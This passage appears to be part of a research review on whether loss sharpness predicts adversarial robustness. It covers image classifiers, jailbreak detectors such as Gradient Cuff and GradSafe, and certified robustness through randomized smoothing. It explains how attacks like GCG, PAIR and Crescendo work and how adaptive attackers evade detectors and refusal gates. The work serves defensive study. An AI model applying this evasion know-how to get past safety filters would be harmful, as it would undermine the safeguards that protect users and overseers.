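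The example also shows a weakness in the bound, which omits the loss's slope because it assumes that training has converged. For a single input, the slope reaches zero only as p reaches 1. Suppose an attacker shrinks the features of the a = 1 classifier by 10%, which moves them towards the decision boundary. The loss rises by 0.026, with 0.024 from the slope and 0.002 from the curvature. The omitted slope term is more than ten times the curvature term, which sharpness controls. A nonzero slope can likewise outweigh curvature when an attacker changes a prompt.

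### What happens when the last layer is rescaled

Walter and colleagues applied the same manipulation to real classifiers. They trained four kinds of convolutional network on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two standard sets of small photographs with 10 and 100 classes. They then multiplied the last layer's weights by factors from 0.25 to 50, without retraining. Larger factors make the loss flatter, so they could change sharpness while keeping everything else the network had learned.

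Their first test used a weak version of projected gradient descent (PGD), the image attack on which Auto-PGD is based. The attack had 25 steps of 0.001 each, for pixel values between 0 and 1. The original ResNet-18, a common image network, still classified 90.33% of the test images correctly under this attack. As the bound predicts, the loss rose much less in flatter versions, and hardly at all at the largest factors. In one example, the loss climbed from the first step with a factor of 0.5, but with a factor of 50 it stayed almost constant for most of the attack and then rose sharply.

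The length of this flat stretch, called the basin width, varied from image to image. In the unscaled network, images with lower sharpness tended to have wider basins, though the relationship was weaker on CIFAR-100. Sharpness, measured on the clean image alone, therefore partly predicts how far an attack must go before the loss rises steeply. But an image that the network classifies confidently is usually further from the decision boundary, and confidence also lowers its sharpness, so sharpness may predict basin width no better than confidence does. The basins were also too narrow to stop a somewhat stronger attack from changing the label.

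A second test used a standard attack that can change each pixel value by up to 8/255. The original ResNet-18 got 0% of the attacked images right. After Walter and colleagues multiplied its last layer by 100, its accuracy under attack rose to 93%, the same as on clean images. Across scaling factors, sharpness correlated strongly with accuracy under attack.

The rescaled networks only appeared more robust, because the images that had fooled the original network fooled them too, with a 100% success rate. The flatter loss had just prevented the attack from finding those images, an effect researchers call gradient masking. PGD follows the slope of the loss, which shrinks along with 1 − p. In the two-class example with a = 100, 1 − p is about 10⁻⁸⁷, too small for the 32-bit numbers that such software commonly uses, so the computed slope is exactly zero and the attack has no direction to follow.

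A study of language models could make the same mistake if it compared weight-space sharpness with the success of GCG, which also relies on gradients. Flatter models might seem to resist attack better only because their gradients are less useful for finding prompts that work. A researcher can check for this by trying adversarial prompts found on another model, or an attack such as PAIR that needs no gradients.

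### Sharpness along the path of an attack

Walter and colleagues also measured sharpness at each step of the standard attack on the unscaled networks. It rose quickly, peaked where the predicted label changed, and then fell to almost zero while the loss kept rising, as in the two-class table. They call this flat region of confident errors the "uncanny valley". Their estimates for four earlier layers of one network showed the same rise and fall. In a result they describe as preliminary, a single threshold on sharpness could separate clean from attacked images with about 92% accuracy. An attacker who knew of the threshold could probably evade it by stopping at a point with ordinary sharpness.

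*The Uncanny Valley* (Walter, Adilova and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper by the same group, made the same measurement on adversarially trained networks. In these networks the peak came later in the attack, and the most strongly trained ones stayed in a sharp region throughout attacks that changed pixels by up to 12/255. When the limit was 24/255, most of the networks again had flat regions where they misclassified images. Adversarial training had moved these regions further from the original images but had not eliminated them.

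The later paper gives the clearest case in which sharpness does not predict which of two models is more robust. An adversarially trained ResNet-18 had basins about 20 times as wide as those of an ordinary one, but the traces of their Hessians were similar, at about 1.0 and 0.6 respectively. The adversarially trained network was far more robust but, if anything, slightly sharper, which Walter and colleagues attribute to its lower confidence.

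*The Uncanny Valley* also applies the GCG attack to three language models, Vicuna, Llama 2 and Guanaco. It again measures sharpness in the weights, using the adversarial prompt as it changes during the attack. Some prompts moved into sharper regions and then into flatter ones, but they rarely reached a truly flat region. Walter and colleagues suggest that this is because tokens are discrete and the available attacks on language models are comparatively weak. The experiment did not test whether sharpness at the original prompt predicts whether the attack succeeds.

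Walter and colleagues conclude that flatness gives local but not global robustness. They add that for the loss to stay low over a wider area, it "needs to curve sharply away from the data manifold", the region where realistic inputs lie. They also cite Kanai and colleagues, who found that smoothing the loss with respect to the input often makes it less flat in the weights.

### Flatness on attacked images

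Several earlier papers found that flat networks were more robust, which seems to contradict this, but they measured a different loss. Adversarial training minimizes the loss on attacked images, known as the adversarial or robust loss, and these papers measured how much that loss rises when the weights change.

In *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization*, Wu, Xia and Wang (2020) wanted to solve the problem of overfitting. They adversarially trained a network on CIFAR-10 for 200 passes through the data. By the end, it classified 84% of attacked training images correctly but only 43% of attacked test images. This gap widened during the second half of training, as the adversarial loss became sharper. Variants of adversarial training with smaller gaps also had flatter adversarial losses. Earlier researchers had missed this connection because they reused attacked images made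 for the original weights, whereas Wu and colleagues attacked the images again after each weight change.

They then made flatness part of the training with a method called adversarial weight perturbation. Like SAM, it shifts the weights before each update, but it uses the loss on attacked images. It takes about 8% more time than adversarial training alone. On CIFAR-10, the best accuracy under attack during training rose from 52.79% to 55.39%. Accuracy under attack at the end of training rose much more, from 44.44% to 54.73%, because the method prevented most of the overfitting.

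Flatness alone was not enough, however. Among the existing methods that Wu and colleagues compared, stopping adversarial training early produced the flattest network, but not the most robust one on test images. Its gap between training and test robustness was the smallest because its accuracy on attacked training images was also low, at about 60%. Larger weight perturbations likewise made the loss even flatter but reduced robustness. A flat adversarial loss helps a network stay as robust on new images as it is on training images, but its robustness on training images may be low.

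Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2021), in *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima*, measured flatness numerically instead of comparing it visually. They took CIFAR-10 classifiers adversarially trained with many different settings and measured the average-case sharpness of the adversarial loss, using weight noise of up to half the size of each layer's weights. Flatter networks tended to be more robust, as sharpness had a correlation of 0.85 with the adversarial loss on test images and a rank correlation of 0.87.

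Other measures of sharpness correlated much less with robustness. The correlation fell to 0.54 when sharpness was measured with worst-case weight changes instead of random ones. One difficulty was that retraining the same baseline network changed the worst-case measure from 6.49 to 5.1. The Hessian's largest eigenvalue did not correlate with robustness at all. Doubling the weights of the network's convolutional layers reduced this eigenvalue from 1,990 to 505, and halving them raised it to 7,936. Robustness stayed the same in both cases because later normalization cancelled the scaling.

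When Stutz and colleagues measured average-case sharpness on clean images instead of attacked ones, its correlation with the adversarial loss was only 0.27. Their results are therefore compatible with those of Walter and colleagues. Flatness measured on attacked images indicates whether a network's resistance to an attack will carry over to new images, but flatness measured on clean images is a poor guide to whether the network resists the attack in the first place.

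The two-class example behaves the same way. Suppose an attack can turn the features by 100 degrees, just far enough to change the label. The a = 5 classifier is more than 90 times as flat as the other at the original input, but 13 times as sharp at the attacked input.

The attacked inputs in this example also point to a possible problem with the 0.85 correlation. At 100 degrees, the a = 5 classifier's loss is both sharper and higher, 1.90 against 0.88, even though the two classifiers make the same mistakes. If networks differed only in confidence, sharpness and adversarial loss would still rise together. Similarly, Stutz and colleagues noticed that when the adversarial loss was above about 2.3, the loss of a uniform guess among 10 classes, lowering it mostly made wrong answers less confident and had little effect on the number of errors. Sharpness also tracked the error rate, but less closely.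 The flattest network they list was trained with Entropy-SGD, a method that looks for flat regions, and had a 58.6% error rate under attack. A somewhat sharper network trained on extra unlabeled images had an error rate of 48.9%.

Another drawback of measuring the adversarial loss is that evaluators have to run the attack, so they already know how often it succeeds. Flatness may then help them estimate whether the result will hold for new inputs, but they can no longer use it to find weaknesses before anyone has invented the attack that exploits them.

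Yoo and Yoon (2026), in *A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness*, study data augmentation, which trains a network on altered copies of its images. They use flat minima to derive a condition under which augmentation makes the network robust to many kinds of change in the data, and they test their argument on corrupted and attacked images. But augmentation directly changes what the network learns about altered images, so the resulting robustness need not come from flatness.

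### Training on clean images with SAM

SAM is harder to explain, because it flattens the loss on clean images and still improves robustness somewhat. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Alone can Improve Adversarial Robustness* (Wei, Zhu and Zhang, 2023) reported that SAM made classifiers more robust than standard training did, with no loss of accuracy on clean images. *On the Duality Between Sharpness-Aware Minimization and Adversarial Training* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2024) followed up with a larger set of experiments. The table gives its results on CIFAR-100 under AutoAttack, a standard combination of attacks. The total change to each image had a length of at most 32/255, a quarter of the limit Wu and colleagues used in comparable tests.

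| Training | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Adam, a standard optimizer | 76.0% | 3.4% |
| SGD, a standard optimizer | 76.5% | 11.4% |
| SAM, radius 0.4 | 78.7% | 25.4% |
| Adversarial training, limit 16/255 | 74.3% | 57.9% |
| Adversarial training, limit 128/255 | 64.2% | 57.5% |

SAM more than doubled SGD's accuracy under attack and did better on clean images. Larger SAM radii raised accuracy under attack further, up to 30.1% at a radius of 0.5. However, the attack was small, and the SAM network still failed on about three quarters of the images. Even very mild adversarial training was more than twice as effective as SAM, though its accuracy on clean images was about two points lower than SGD's. Adam and SGD differed by eight points, so an ordinary choice of optimizer can also matter.

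Gradient masking probably does not account for all of SAM's gain. AutoAttack includes one attack that needs no gradients, and Zhang and colleagues also tried Pixle, another gradient-free attack, which rearranges pixels. Accuracy under Pixle was 1.8% with SGD and 5.4% with SAM, so the network trained with SAM did better but still misclassified most of the attacked images. On images with ordinary corruptions such as fog and snow, plain SAM did slightly worse than SGD, at 32.6% against 34.9%, though two variants of SAM did slightly better.

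Zhang and colleagues begin their explanation with the linear-layer identity and then turn to what the network learns. They analyze a simple classifier that can use one reliable feature and many weak features. Small perturbations can flip only the weak ones. Each weak feature has an average value of η in the direction of the correct class. Adversarial training with perturbations of size ε multiplies the relative weight on the reliable feature by η/(η − ε). SAM with a weight perturbation of the same size multiplies it by approximately 1 + ⅔ε². If η is 0.1 and ε is 0.05, adversarial training doubles the relative weight, while SAM increases it by less than 0.2%.

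In both the model and the experiments, SAM helps in the same direction as adversarial training but much less. The model also suggests that robustness improves because the classifier relies on better features, and that flatness is what SAM trains for but not the direct cause. The experiments cannot show whether the features or the flatness is responsible, because their comparisons change the sharpness without holding the features or the network's confidence fixed.

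In their one experiment on language, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned DistilBERT, a small language model, to judge whether film reviews were positive or negative, then attacked it by replacing words. SAM reduced the success rate of one attack from 22.7% to 17.1% and of another from 84.1% to 74.5%, with accuracy on unaltered reviews almost unchanged. DistilBERT is a transformer, an architecture to which the last-layer argument does not apply. However, these attacks made small edits to an existing review to switch the model between two possible answers, whereas a jailbreak can rewrite the whole prompt and has to change a long generated answer.

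## Does curvature around a prompt show where attacks succeed?

Two networks can look almost identical in weight space even when one is far easier to fool than the other. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2018) showed this in *Interpreting Adversarial Robustness* with two copies of a CIFAR-10 image classifier, one trained normally and one trained adversarially. Both classified about 90% of clean images correctly. When an attack could change each pixel value by up to 8 out of 255, accuracy fell to 0.0% for the normally trained copy and 44.71% for the adversarially trained one.

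Yu and colleagues compared the loss surfaces of an ordinary image network and an adversarially trained one. Both surfaces were wide and flat when they varied the weights in two directions. When they varied the pixels instead, images sat in small, steep-sided valleys in the ordinary network and in much wider valleys in the adversarially trained one. They compared the surfaces only by eye, but the result makes sense because an attacker changes the pixels. Jailbreaks change the prompt, so the corresponding surface to examine is the loss around the prompt.

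### Slope and curvature around an image

Yu and colleagues mostly studied a margin instead of the usual loss. This margin is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class. Like the refusal margin, it reaches zero at a boundary, which here is where the label changes. It also keeps varying when the network is confident and the usual loss levels off. The boundary was far away in random directions, but in directions chosen by an attack it was sometimes within a change of 1 out of 255 per pixel. A few random probes can therefore miss a nearby boundary that an attacker would find.

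They also derived a condition for the label to survive. If the margin is t, then to second order no change δ can flip the label as long as

Σ |Jᵢ| |δᵢ| + ½ Σ |λᵢ| yᵢ² < t

Here Jᵢ is the slope of the margin with respect to pixel i, the λᵢ are the eigenvalues of the margin's Hessian, and yᵢ is how far δ moves along the i-th eigenvector. Yu and colleagues propose the average size of the slopes and eigenvalues as a robustness score that can be computed without running an attack. The condition ignores terms beyond second order, so it holds only approximately.

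The slope term matters because a surface can be steep without being curved. A straight ramp has zero curvature, and an attacker can walk down it easily. This was the point of a disagreement about how to train robust classifiers. One earlier method, local linearization, penalizes a loss for departing from a straight line near each image. Xu, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Defense via Local Flatness Regularization*, argue that the loss should be flat and not just straight. Their method penalizes the steepest slope γ anywhere within a distance ε of the image, which gives the bound

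loss at the altered image ≤ loss at the original + ε × γ

The proof adds up the slope along the straight line between the two images. Unlike the second-order condition, this bound holds exactly, because γ covers the whole neighborhood and not just its center. But the training algorithm searches for the steepest point and may not find it, so the true γ could be large even when the measured γ is small.

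Xu and colleagues tested defenses on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, using a 40-step attack that could change each pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. Accuracy under attack was 2.04% with ordinary training, 95.37% with adversarial training, 95.63% with local linearization, which penalizes departures from a straight line, and 96.82% with their own method, which penalizes slope. Their method's lead over local linearization was small, and MNIST is a very easy task. Both methods kept accuracy on clean images above 99%, whereas the curvature penalty described earlier, tested on harder images, lowered one network's clean accuracy by more than 13 points.

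### Surfaces that only look flat

The same experiment shows how much a network's apparent robustness depends on the attack. The ordinary network kept 33.69% accuracy against an attack that takes one large step along the initial slope, but only 2.04% against the 40-step attack. A single step follows only the slope at the starting point, which may be a poor guide to where the boundary is.

Gradient masking is an extreme version of this problem, in which the attack has no slope to follow even though inputs that fool the network are nearby. Extreme confidence caused it in the networks with enlarged last layers, and rounding can also cause it. Suppose a classifier has margin 1 − x for an input x, so its label flips at x = 1. If a developer adds a step that rounds x down to the nearest tenth, the margin becomes a staircase whose slope is zero almost everywhere. A gradient attack that starts at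 x = 0.05 then has no direction to follow, but the label still flips at x = 1, and an attacker can find that point by trying larger values.

A robustness score based on slope and curvature at a point would also rate the staircase as perfectly safe. Training a network to have small gradients can lead to the same mistake, because the slope can shrink where it is measured without the decision boundary moving farther away. All four attacks that Xu and colleagues ran follow gradients, so their results do not fully rule out this problem.

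### What a derivative means for a prompt

If each token's embedding has 4,096 numbers, a ten-token prompt becomes a table of 40,960 numbers, and each number has a slope, just as each pixel does. Nearly every image close to a real image is also a valid image, but a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows only 32,000 possible rows in the table. A small step from one of these rows usually gives a row that doesn't match any token, so nobody could produce it by typing a prompt.

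The slope is still useful for choosing a real substitution. If g is the gradient at one position in the prompt, then replacing token a with token b changes the loss by approximately

gᵀ(embedding of b − embedding of a)

GCG ranks possible replacements in essentially this way. The estimate is often wrong because the jump between tokens is large, so the attack uses the gradient only to find promising candidates. It then runs the model on a selection of them and keeps the one that works best.

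Software can compute the exact gradient of the log-probability of a fixed phrase, such as "Sure". The probability that the model refuses in any wording is harder to differentiate, because the model has to write answers and something has to judge whether they are refusals. Researchers therefore have to estimate its gradient by changing the embeddings and counting refusals.

### How Gradient Cuff measures steepness

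Hu and colleagues built Gradient Cuff on such an estimate. The detector handles each prompt as follows:

1. It samples ten answers and searches them for stock refusal phrases. The share without such a phrase is f, the estimated refusal loss. If f is below one half, it rejects the prompt.
2. Otherwise, it draws a random vector u, adds 0.02u to the embedding of every token in the prompt, samples ten more answers and computes f again.
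3. It repeats step 2 for ten random vectors and combines the results into an estimated gradient, Σ (change in f / 0.02) × u.
4. If the estimated gradient is longer than a threshold, it rejects the prompt. The developer chooses the threshold in advance so that the detector rejects no more than a set share of benign prompts.

A full check requires generating 110 answers, although batching them reduces the delay. The search also adds the same vector to every token, so it never moves two tokens in different directions and covers only a small part of embedding space.

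Hu and colleagues tested the detector on 100 harmful requests, altered by each of six attacks, and on 100 benign prompts from a public chatbot site. They also ran it without the steepness check, which shows what the estimated gradient adds.

| Model | Detector | Attack prompts rejected | Benign prompts rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Refusal check only | 69.8% | 1.2% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | With steepness, 1% limit | 79.7% | 1.2% |
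| Llama-2-7B-Chat | With steepness, 5% limit | 88.3% | 2.2% |
| Vicuna-7B | Refusal check only | 29.6% | 0.8% |
| Vicuna-7B | With steepness, 1% limit | 53.6% | 1.0% |
| Vicuna-7B | With steepness, 5% limit | 74.3% | 3.4% |

The steepness check added the most on Vicuna, which refused less often to begin with. For comparison, LLaMA-Guard, a separate model trained to recognize unsafe content, rejected 76.0% of attack prompts on Llama 2 and 77.3% on Vicuna, and wrongly rejected 4.0% of benign prompts in both cases.

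However, some of this steepness may be sampling noise from prompts that the model sometimes answers and sometimes refuses. Suppose the model answers a prompt 80% of the time and f is flat around it. With only ten answers per estimate, the standard deviation is about 13 percentage points for each estimate of f and about 18 points for the difference between two estimates. The estimated gradient will typically be as large as if f had truly changed by 18 points in every random direction. A benign prompt that the model always answers produces no noise. A simpler detector that rejected any prompt the model refused even once in ten tries might therefore catch many of the same attacks.

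Noise cannot be the whole explanation, though. In *Computational Safety for Generative AI* (2026), Pin-Yu Chen, who also co-wrote Gradient Cuff, plots the average surface around 100 GCG prompts and 100 benign prompts on Vicuna. Around benign prompts, the model almost always answers, and embedding noise makes little difference. Around GCG prompts, the chance of an answer is highest at the prompt itself and falls quickly in every direction plotted. A slope alone would make the surface fall on one side and rise on the other, so a fall on both sides is a sign of curvature. Gradient Cuff aims to estimate slope, but its finite steps also pick up this curvature.

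The model's compliance is sharp here, rather than its refusal. The attack prompt lies on a narrow peak where the model answers, and randomly perturbing the prompt tends to restore the refusal. Curvature can therefore help identify an attack prompt after someone has written it. To predict which requests an attacker could get answered, an evaluator needs to examine the surface around the original request, where the model still refuses.

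### Attackers who know about the detector

An attacker who knows that a defender measures steepness can look for prompts where it is lower. Hu and colleagues tested their detector against adapted versions of PAIR, GCG and TAP, a relative of PAIR that explores a tree of candidate prompts. On Vicuna, the share of PAIR prompts that the detector rejected fell from 69.4% to 35.6%. In the other five combinations of model and attack, the rejected share changed by about five percentage points or less. Hu and colleagues were testing their own defense, and an attacker with more time or a different method might do better.

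GCG may have adapted poorly because it changes individual tokens and tends to produce near-gibberish, while PAIR can rewrite the whole request. Rewriting fluently gives PAIR more ways to reach a region of prompts that the model readily answers.

Pin-Yu Chen also compares Gradient Cuff with a later method, Token Highlighter, which replaces the 110 answers with an exact gradient. Token Highlighter calculates how strongly each token's embedding affects the probability of a fixed agreeable opening, then shrinks the embeddings of the most influential tokens before the model answers. On Vicuna, both methods greatly reduced the average success of six attacks without much loss of answer quality, but Token Highlighter needed much less computation. This suggests that much of the useful signal is in the first-order slope and in a few tokens.

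Researchers still use Gradient Cuff as a baseline. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) runs it with the same ten answers and ten directions, and a fixed threshold of 100. Gradient length depends on the scale of a model's embeddings, so the same threshold can be stricter for one model than for another.

Attackers can also adapt to defenses that act on a model's internal states. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) tested a gate that strengthens refusal when it detects an attack. The gate cut the success rate of optimized suffixes from 41.0% to 18.0%, but the rate rose to 44.0% when the attacker also optimized against the gate.

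### Pushing on a model's activations

Activations vary continuously, so a researcher can change them slightly even if the result doesn't correspond to any real text. The researcher can then start from a harmful prompt that the model refuses and measure how large a change is needed to get an answer. Gu, Huang and colleagues (2025) did this with 100 harmful requests and 12 open models in *Probing the Robustness of Large Language Models Safety to Latent Perturbations*. They added random noise at one layer each time the model produced a token, and had another language model, QwQ-32B, judge the answers.

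Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct rarely complied without the noise. With random noise at its most vulnerable layer, it gave a harmful answer to 41% of the requests. For 96% of the requests, noise in at least one layer produced a harmful answer. Replacing the random noise with a direction computed from the gradient raised success to 82% at the most vulnerable layer and to 99% for at least one layer. For Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, the same change raised success at the most vulnerable layer from 45% to 74%.

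Gu and colleagues rescale the noise to have the same mean and spread as the activation, which makes it roughly as long as the activation. Two random directions in thousands of dimensions are almost perpendicular, so adding the noise turns the activation by about 45 degrees, although the paper describes these shifts as small. The 96% also counts a request as a success if the attack works at any layer, with one try at each. If each of 32 layers had an independent 10% chance of success, 97% of requests would succeed at one or more layers. The results show that large internal disturbances often break refusals, but they do not establish that the surface is sharp close to the original activation.

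Sharpness in this work is the rise in the negative log-probability of the model's original response. The gradient-based attack raised this loss more than random noise did and succeeded more often. This compares two attacks, so it does not show whether a jailbreak is more likely to succeed on a request whose loss rises quickly than on one whose loss rises slowly.

Vulnerability seems to be concentrated in certain layers. *Activation Approximations Can Incur Safety Vulnerabilities Even in Aligned LLMs* (2025) studies the small errors that developers introduce when they simplify a model's internal calculations to make it run faster. Adding artificial errors during training to the layers where they most affect safety made refusals more robust, while adding them to other layers helped little or not at all and made the model less useful. *Aligned but Fragile* (2026) similarly reports that noise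 in activations or weights, or rounding the weights, can undermine safety training. It tries to fix this by retraining only the critical layers.

Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2024), in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, started from successful jailbreaks instead and pushed activations in the opposite direction. For each type of jailbreak, they averaged the difference in activations between requests with and without the jailbreak. They then subtracted this average from the activations of four chat models as the models processed other jailbreaks that had previously worked.

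Subtracting almost any of these vectors restored most refusals, cutting the average success rate from 100% to between 0% and 14%, depending on the model and the vector. A random vector of the same length lowered it only to between 57% and 71%. Random pushes still undid roughly a third of successful jailbreaks, which fits the idea that many of them sit on a narrow peak. But some of that drop came from noise that garbled the answer, so it is only a rough measure of the change in compliance. For example, the random vector reduced the success rate of one role-play attack on Qwen to 30% largely because the model stopped after a few words.

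### Can the original request give a warning?

Chen and colleagues' work on refusal-escape directions comes closest to studying the path from a refused request to a working jailbreak. They examined five models and five attacks, with 100 pairs of prompts for each combination. The model refused the first prompt in each pair and answered the second, its jailbroken version. The researchers drew a straight line between the two prompts in embedding space, filling in all-zero vectors where one prompt had no matching token, and checked the model's answers along the line.

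In a substantial share of cases the model began to comply in the first half of the line, and in many cases within the first 5%. If the boundary is often that close to the original request, slopes measured at the request could be informative. But every pair ended in a successful attack, so there were no failed attacks to compare with. The all-zero vectors also change the request before any movement begins, which may explain some of the earliest successes.

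Chen and colleagues' other results are harder to interpret because of how they define the escape direction. They first find the direction in which a small change to the original request most affects the model's lean towards answering, and treat it as the model's perception of harm. The escape direction is whatever sensitivity remains after removing that direction, so for the original request it is zero by definition. Extra tokens add new coordinates, and any sensitivity in those coordinates counts as escape. They found that the escape direction accounted for nearly all of the shift towards answering along the line. But they had removed only one direction out of many thousands, so this result would be likely even if that direction had little to do with harm.

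A good forecast would also have to work for individual requests, because they differ greatly in how hard they are to jailbreak. Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, describes the difference as a barrier whose height is

barrier = −log(average chance that one attempt succeeds)

The attempts in this study mostly add random noise to the embeddings of a harmful request and then sample an answer. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, barrier heights averaged 4.40, with a standard deviation of 1.76. The table shows the chances of success calculated from these figures.

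| Request | Barrier | One attempt | At least once in 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| One standard deviation easier | 2.64 | 7.1% | 99.9% |
| Average | 4.40 | 1.2% | 71% |
| One standard deviation harder | 6.16 | 0.2% | 19% |

A model would refuse each of these three requests most of the time, but after 100 attempts an attacker would almost certainly have an answer to the first and probably not to the third. Across four chat models, the standard deviation of barrier heights ranged from 0.55 to 1.89, so a single average describes some models much better than others. The average heights also do not rank the models fairly, because Biroli adjusted the amount of noise for each one. Biroli calculated the barriers from counts of successful attacks and did not test whether the slope or curvature around a request could predict its barrier.

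*Refusal Is Not Robustness* (2026) tries to estimate something similar by adding up the probability of harmful answers among the likely alternatives to the answer the model actually gives. For harmful requests placed in known jailbreak templates, this total correlated with the share of 100 sampled answers that a classifier judged harmful. The total measures how probable harmful answers already are, not how quickly that probability changes. Like the refusal margin, it is a baseline that a measure of sharpness would need to beat. It was also computed with the template already in place, so the correlation does not show that the same measure on the bare request would have predicted the attack's success.

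### Attacks that look like ordinary prompts

Steepness is useful for detection only if a successful attack leaves the model close to refusing. Suppose the model answers with probability p = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), where s is how strongly it leans towards answering. The slope of p is then p(1 − p) times the slope of s. At s = 1, the model answers 73% of the time and the factor p(1 − p) is 0.20. At s = 5, it answers 99.3% of the time and the factor is 0.007, about 30 times smaller. An attack that makes the model very likely to answer therefore flattens the slope that a detector looks for. Similarly, an image classifier's confident mistakes can go undetected in flat regions beyond its decision boundary.

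Some evidence suggests that successful attacks bring a prompt's activations close to those of safe prompts. In *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers on an artificial language in which each prompt combined an operation with the text to apply it to. Some combinations counted as unsafe, just as "design" is harmless with "bicycle" but not with "bomb", and safety training taught the models to answer these with a special empty token. This training also separated the activations of safe and unsafe prompts into two clusters. Jain and colleagues found the same separation in Llama 2 and Llama 3 chat models. In the artificial setting, more successful types of jailbreak produced activations closer to those of safe prompts.

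They also measured the slope of the model's highest output score with respect to its input. Safety training made this slope smaller for unsafe prompts and larger for safe ones, and the slopes for strong jailbreaks overlapped with those for safe prompts. These results are compatible with Gradient Cuff, which found the surface flat around benign prompts and steep around attacks, because Gradient Cuff measured the chance of a refusal instead of the highest score. Changing a harmless question slightly may change the first word of the answer, which affects the highest score, while leaving the chance of a refusal at zero. Training methods that caused a larger drop in the slope for unsafe prompts also produced models that were harder to jailbreak. Those methods may have strengthened the refusals in other ways too, so the lower slope need not be the cause.

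Only some attacks make a harmful prompt resemble a safe one in the model's activations. *HARC* (2026) measures activations along two directions, one for harmfulness and one for refusal. The role-play attack DAN weakened the refusal signal but left harmfulness intact, while PAIR reduced the harmfulness signal and activated the refusal one. CodeAttack, which disguises a request as a programming task, suppressed both, leaving its prompts close to benign ones. A detector tuned to one of these patterns could easily miss another. Ball and colleagues found that effective jailbreaks usually lowered the harmfulness signal, but that the size of the reduction did not clearly correlate with how well they worked.

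The clearest failure of a gradient-based detector is GradSafe's performance on real users' conversations. GradSafe pairs a prompt with the answer "Sure" and computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the model's weights, not its input. It flags the prompt if this gradient points in a similar direction to the gradients of known unsafe prompts. In *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?*, Sheta, Deuja and colleagues (2026) applied GradSafe to 537 jailbreak conversations written by people, using Llama 3.1 8B. GradSafe separated the jailbreaks from synthetic benign conversations with an AUC of 0.98, but from real users' benign conversations with an AUC of only 0.76. A threshold set on the synthetic data flagged more than 90% of the real benign conversations as unsafe. Gradient Cuff's reported false-alarm rates could also be too low, because Hu and colleagues removed toxic and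 incomplete prompts from their benign set.

Sheta and colleagues then tested GradSafe on 149 successful conversations from Crescendo, an automated attack that starts with innocent questions and gradually leads the model to the harmful request. When GradSafe scored one user message at a time, it did no better than chance, with an AUC of 0.50. When it scored several messages together, it rated the successful attacks as safer than ordinary conversations. Crescendo was not designed to evade GradSafe, but its messages stay close to ordinary ones, and much of the harmful context builds up in the model's own replies, which GradSafe does not process.

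## What can a robustness certificate guarantee about refusals?

Slope and curvature describe a model's behavior only very close to a prompt, and an attack may succeed slightly farther away. A robustness certificate is a proof that a decision stays the same for every input within a stated distance of the original, called the certified radius. Unlike a test, it covers even attacks within that radius that nobody has invented yet.

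### Surviving attacks is weaker than proof

Even if every known attack on a model fails, some untried prompt may still succeed. The share of harmful requests that a model refuses under attack is therefore an upper bound on its worst-case robustness, while a certificate gives a lower bound.

The upper bound can fall a long way when the attack improves. In *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested several defenses on 50 harmful requests, counting an answer as a refusal if it contained a stock refusal phrase. One defense was a perplexity filter, which rejects prompts that look like gibberish. With the filter on, the system refused all the requests when they had optimized the adversarial suffixes against Llama-3-8B alone, but none when they had optimized them against the model and filter together.

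A small flaw in an attack can also make a defense look strong. A suffix may be split into tokens one way during the search and another way when the model finally reads it. When Chen and colleagues did not correct this mismatch, the success rate of a 100-step search fell from 88.0% to 9.3%. An evaluator who missed this would have concluded that the filter stops about nine in ten attacks.

Defenses that randomly alter the prompt are even harder to evaluate, because an attacker can't easily tell which changes help. With one such defense, Llama-3-8B still refused 82% of requests under the improved attack. Chen and colleagues think this figure is much too optimistic, because the noise can misdirect an attack much as gradient masking does in image classifiers.

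### A guarantee from random noise

In 2019, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter published a certificate for image classifiers based on randomized smoothing. The smoothed model makes many copies of an input and adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every number in each copy. It returns the original model's most common answer across these copies. For a choice between refusing and complying, let p be the probability that the original model refuses a noisy copy. The smoothed model refuses if p is above one half.

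Suppose an attacker moves the input by a distance d. The noisy copies move with it, and more of them may land where the model complies. The proof uses no information about the model except p, so it must hold even for the arrangement of refusals and compliance that helps the attacker most. In that arrangement, the model refuses everything before a flat boundary perpendicular to the attacker's path and complies with everything beyond it, because the move increases the probability of noisy copies by the largest factor at the points furthest along the path.

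The value of p fixes where the wall stands. Along any one direction the noise follows a normal distribution, so a share p of the copies falls short of the wall if it is σΦ⁻¹(p) away. Here Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below z standard deviations above the mean, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. After the attacker's move, the probability of refusal is still at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ)

This drops to one half when the attacker reaches the wall, which gives

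certified radius = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

With σ = 0.5, a refusal that holds on 99% of noisy copies has a certified radius of 0.5 × 2.33, or 1.16, while one that holds on 90% has a radius of 0.5 × 1.28, or 0.64.

The formula turns an average-case measurement of flatness into a worst-case guarantee. Like average-case sharpness, p is an average over random directions, but the radius holds in every direction, including the one the best attacker would choose. It holds because averaging over noise limits how quickly the smoothed model's answer can change. A small region of compliance close to the prompt could make the original model easy to attack while hardly affecting the average. In their study of basins in weight space, Chen and colleagues similarly use a smoothed model to bound the damage from weight changes.

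The guarantee applies only to the smoothed model. The original model may comply with an input even if it refuses nearly all of its noisy copies, so a developer has to deploy the noise and the vote along with the model. The evaluator also has to estimate p from a limited number of samples. If the model refuses all n noisy copies, the evaluator can be 99% confident only that p is at least 0.01^(1/n), which limits the certified radius.

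| Noisy copies, all refused | Lower bound on p | Certified radius at σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 63.1% | 0.17 |
| 100 | 95.5% | 0.85 |
| 1,000 | 99.54% | 1.30 |
| 100,000 | 99.995% | 1.96 |

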